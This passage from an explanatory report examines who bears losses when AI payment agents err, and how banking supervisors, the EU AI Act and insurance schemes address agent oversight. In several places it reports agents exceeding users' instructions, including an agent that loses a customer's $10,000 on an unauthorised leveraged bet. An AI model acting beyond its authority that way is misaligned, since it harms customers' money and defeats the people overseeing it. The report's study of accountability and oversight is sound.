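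Such terms may have less effect than they seem to because, as Benton notes, a bank can't use a contract to make a customer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. If the law treats the laptop as authorised, the father bears the loss even without the new terms. If it doesn't, the terms can't remove his protection. The terms may still discourage customers from complaining. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December.

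The Consumer Bankers Association expects no quick change in the law and says none may be necessary. It suggests that banks, merchants and AI developers could write private rules, as the card networks did. UK Finance's *Response to call for views* (2025) similarly asks British regulators to apply existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones.

Visa's private rules for agents already require companies that offer payment agents to register, check the user's identity and consent, and apply the user's limits. However, the October 2026 edition also makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent's provider does. It adds no new dispute procedure, so the father could still use the existing ones.

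Merchants worry about paying for mistakes they did not make. A shop that delivers what an agent ordered may still have to refund a customer who regrets the purchase and describes it as a faulty delivery. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the agent's provider, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

Consumer advocates want companies to bear more of the risk. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) has asked Congress to reject safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability, because they would shift the cost of misconduct to the people it hurts. Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026) calls existing protection for scam victims thin at best. A New York enforcement attorney went further, saying AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents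 Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

The attorney's proposal would give providers a reason to pay for slower configurations. In the invoice example, the slow setting costs $1.45 more per payment and prevents an average loss of about $7.79. A provider that bore the whole loss would choose the slow setting, but one that bore only a tenth of it would save just $0.78 and choose the fast one. But a customer who never bears a loss has little reason to set a clear limit. A reasonable compromise might make the provider pay for losses when the agent breaks a recorded limit, and the customer pay for losses caused by a vague instruction.

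### What financial supervisors require

Payment law mostly deals with who pays after a mistake. Financial supervisors can require firms to prevent mistakes, but most of their rules for agents are unfinished or don't apply to payments. The table shows how the main rules and proposals would affect an agent that makes payments for a bank.

| Rule | Date and legal force | Does it cover the bank's payment agent? |
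|---|---|---|
| American guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) | In effect since 17 April 2026, not binding | No |
| British framework for agentic finance | Planned as of October 2026, no force yet | Probably, but the details are not settled |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management | Proposed in November 2025, guidelines rather than law | Yes |
| Human oversight duty in the EU AI Act | Binding, applies to the listed financial uses from 2 December 2027 | No, unless it also does one of the listed tasks |
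| American AI AGENT Act | Bill introduced on 21 July 2026, not law | Possibly, if it acts for a customer |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers how banks test and monitor their statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

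The guidance also excludes fixed rules from its definition of a model, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The guidance would probably cover a statistical fraud model that scores a payment, but it does not cover the agent that proposes the payment or the fixed rules that decide whether to release it.

This doesn't exempt agents from supervision. Banks should still use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance omits, according to the next sentence of the footnote, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. The consultancy KPMG (2026) says supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but may criticise one whose poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also promised to ask for information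 about banks' use of agents, but had not yet done so by July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion makes it harder for supervisors to compare banks' agents. They fear that a serious incident could then prompt a hasty rule that treats harmless and dangerous agents alike. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, gave them a more specific warning in December 2025 to watch for agents that exceed a user's authority.

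British firms are currently accountable for their agents under the general rules on how they run their business and treat customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that covers an agent's identity, the authority a customer has given it, who is accountable, and how it carries out transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The plan follows a review published in July, in which the FCA said firms will need to know who authorised an agent and what authority it has, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Firms will also need data on what the agent was trying to achieve, what it could see and what happened.

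Singapore's proposed guidelines explicitly cover agents and apply to all financial institutions. A firm would keep a list of its AI systems and assess each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Systems rated higher on these measures would need stronger controls. Ignoring such guidelines is not an offence, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore can take it into account when assessing a firm. The authority's SAFR design is separate from these guidelines.

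The EU AI Act is the strictest of these rules but covers little of finance. Its human oversight duty applies to systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, those are systems that judge whether individuals are creditworthy, or that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The Act excludes fraud detection from the credit category and doesn't list shopping agents. So the duty will apply to an agent that judges people's loan applications, but not to one that only pays invoices or trades shares. An amending law postponed the duty's start from August 2026 to December 2027.

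The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Under the Act, these people should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set the share of errors they must catch. In Anthropic's experiment, testers could refuse a dangerous command, but only 13.6% did so. A firm's reviewers could therefore be trained and able to intervene, yet still miss most errors.

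The American bill, introduced by Senator Mark Warner, concerns agents that act for users. Luitel explains that a "custodial user agent" would have to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way and generally keep real-time records. The bill also directs NIST, the federal standards agency, to find or develop technical standards for proving that a user authorized an agent. It would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment, so the father might have a perfect record of his $500 limit that the shop never saw.

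### Do the rules tie checks to the stakes?

Some of these rules link controls to the risk of a whole system rather than of each action. SR 26-2 calls for more scrutiny of models that matter more to a bank, but does not cover agents. Singapore's proposal would treat a payment agent as one system when assessing risk, even though the agent might send $40 in one payment and $4 million in another. Under the AI Act, oversight should match a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it is mostly up to the firm to decide what that means.

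The AI Act contains one exact rule, which covers certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. None of the rules in the table requires a specific check like this before a large or irreversible payment.

The closest equivalent for purchases is in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026. A consumer could choose whether an agent asks before every purchase, before some purchases or never. A consumer who chose "some" could set a price limit, so the father could require approval for anything above $500. If the provider is paid for suggesting a purchase, it would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen never to be asked. Otherwise, the consumer could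 still let the agent make expensive purchases without asking. This part of the proposal also doesn't cover financial services.

Other laws set duties for particular types of decision. The National Consumer Law Center notes that American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not the lender used AI. These reasons help an applicant challenge a wrong refusal, but they come after the decision.

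Supervisors have good reasons not to set exact thresholds. A loss that would ruin a small firm might be trivial for a large bank, and a fixed limit would encourage people to split payments to stay under it. Supervisors could instead require each firm to set its own thresholds, explain them and measure how many planted errors its checks catch. This would be easier to verify than a general promise of human oversight. For now, more specific advice comes from private sources such as Goodwin, which recommends asking the user again before an agent deals with an unusual merchant, spends an unusually large or small amount, or uses a new payment method.

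### The guarantee gap

Even a well-chosen check can fail. An error rate of one in 2,000 payments doesn't entitle the customer who suffers the error to compensation. Lichtenberg reports that researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies call this the "guarantee gap". The researchers argue that better models make failures rarer but can't guarantee that a particular payment will be right. People who can't limit their possible loss will sensibly give agents only low-risk work.

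The researchers' proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, uses three financial safeguards:

- **Escrow:** a third party holds the provider's fee until someone verifies that the agent has done the work.
- **Collateral:** the provider puts up its own money before its agent can use the customer's.
- **Underwriting:** an insurer charges a premium and agrees to repay the customer if the agent fails.

Escrow is enough for a task such as writing a report, where the customer mainly risks the fee. Underwriting matters more when the agent handles the customer's money. In Lichtenberg's example, an agent asked to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars loses it all on an unauthorised bet with borrowed money, and refunding the fee would cover little of the loss.

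Insurance could also match the amount of checking to the stakes, without a regulator. In the invoice example, the average error causes a net loss of $1,730. An insurer would pay out an average of about $8.65 per payment with the fast setting and $0.87 with the slow one. If premiums reflected that difference, the company would save more on insurance than the $1.45 that the slow setting adds. The insurer would also charge more for larger payments, or require further checks before covering them.

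The insurer first has to know how often the agent fails, and the researchers accept that pricing this risk is the main bottleneck. If the slow setting made one error in a test of 2,000 payments, the average payout could plausibly be anywhere from $0.02 to $4.81 per payment. A new model or a new type of fraud could make a good estimate useless.

Many customers could also claim at once. If 1,000 companies used the same agent and it misdirected $672,000 of each company's payments, as in the earlier example of a mistaken rule about foreign accounts, the total would be $672 million. A car insurer can usually rely on its customers not all crashing on the same day, but an insurer of agents can't be so sure, and customers can recover only what it is able to pay. Large collateral would make payment more certain, but small providers might not be able to afford it.

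A guarantee also wouldn't settle what the customer authorised. Before paying the father, the insurer would have to decide whether the agent had broken his instruction or he had approved the more expensive laptop. Insurance can also make customers and providers less careful, unless they still bear part of each loss. It is much better suited to covering lost money than harm such as a stroke caused by the wrong prescription.

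Guarantees for card purchases may arrive before guarantees for large business payments. American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. A card company can spread the cost of small mistakes over many purchases and already has a system for handling disputes. Covering a company's multimillion-dollar supplier payments would be much riskier. American Banker reports that standard insurance policies still leave significant gaps in coverage for losses involving AI.
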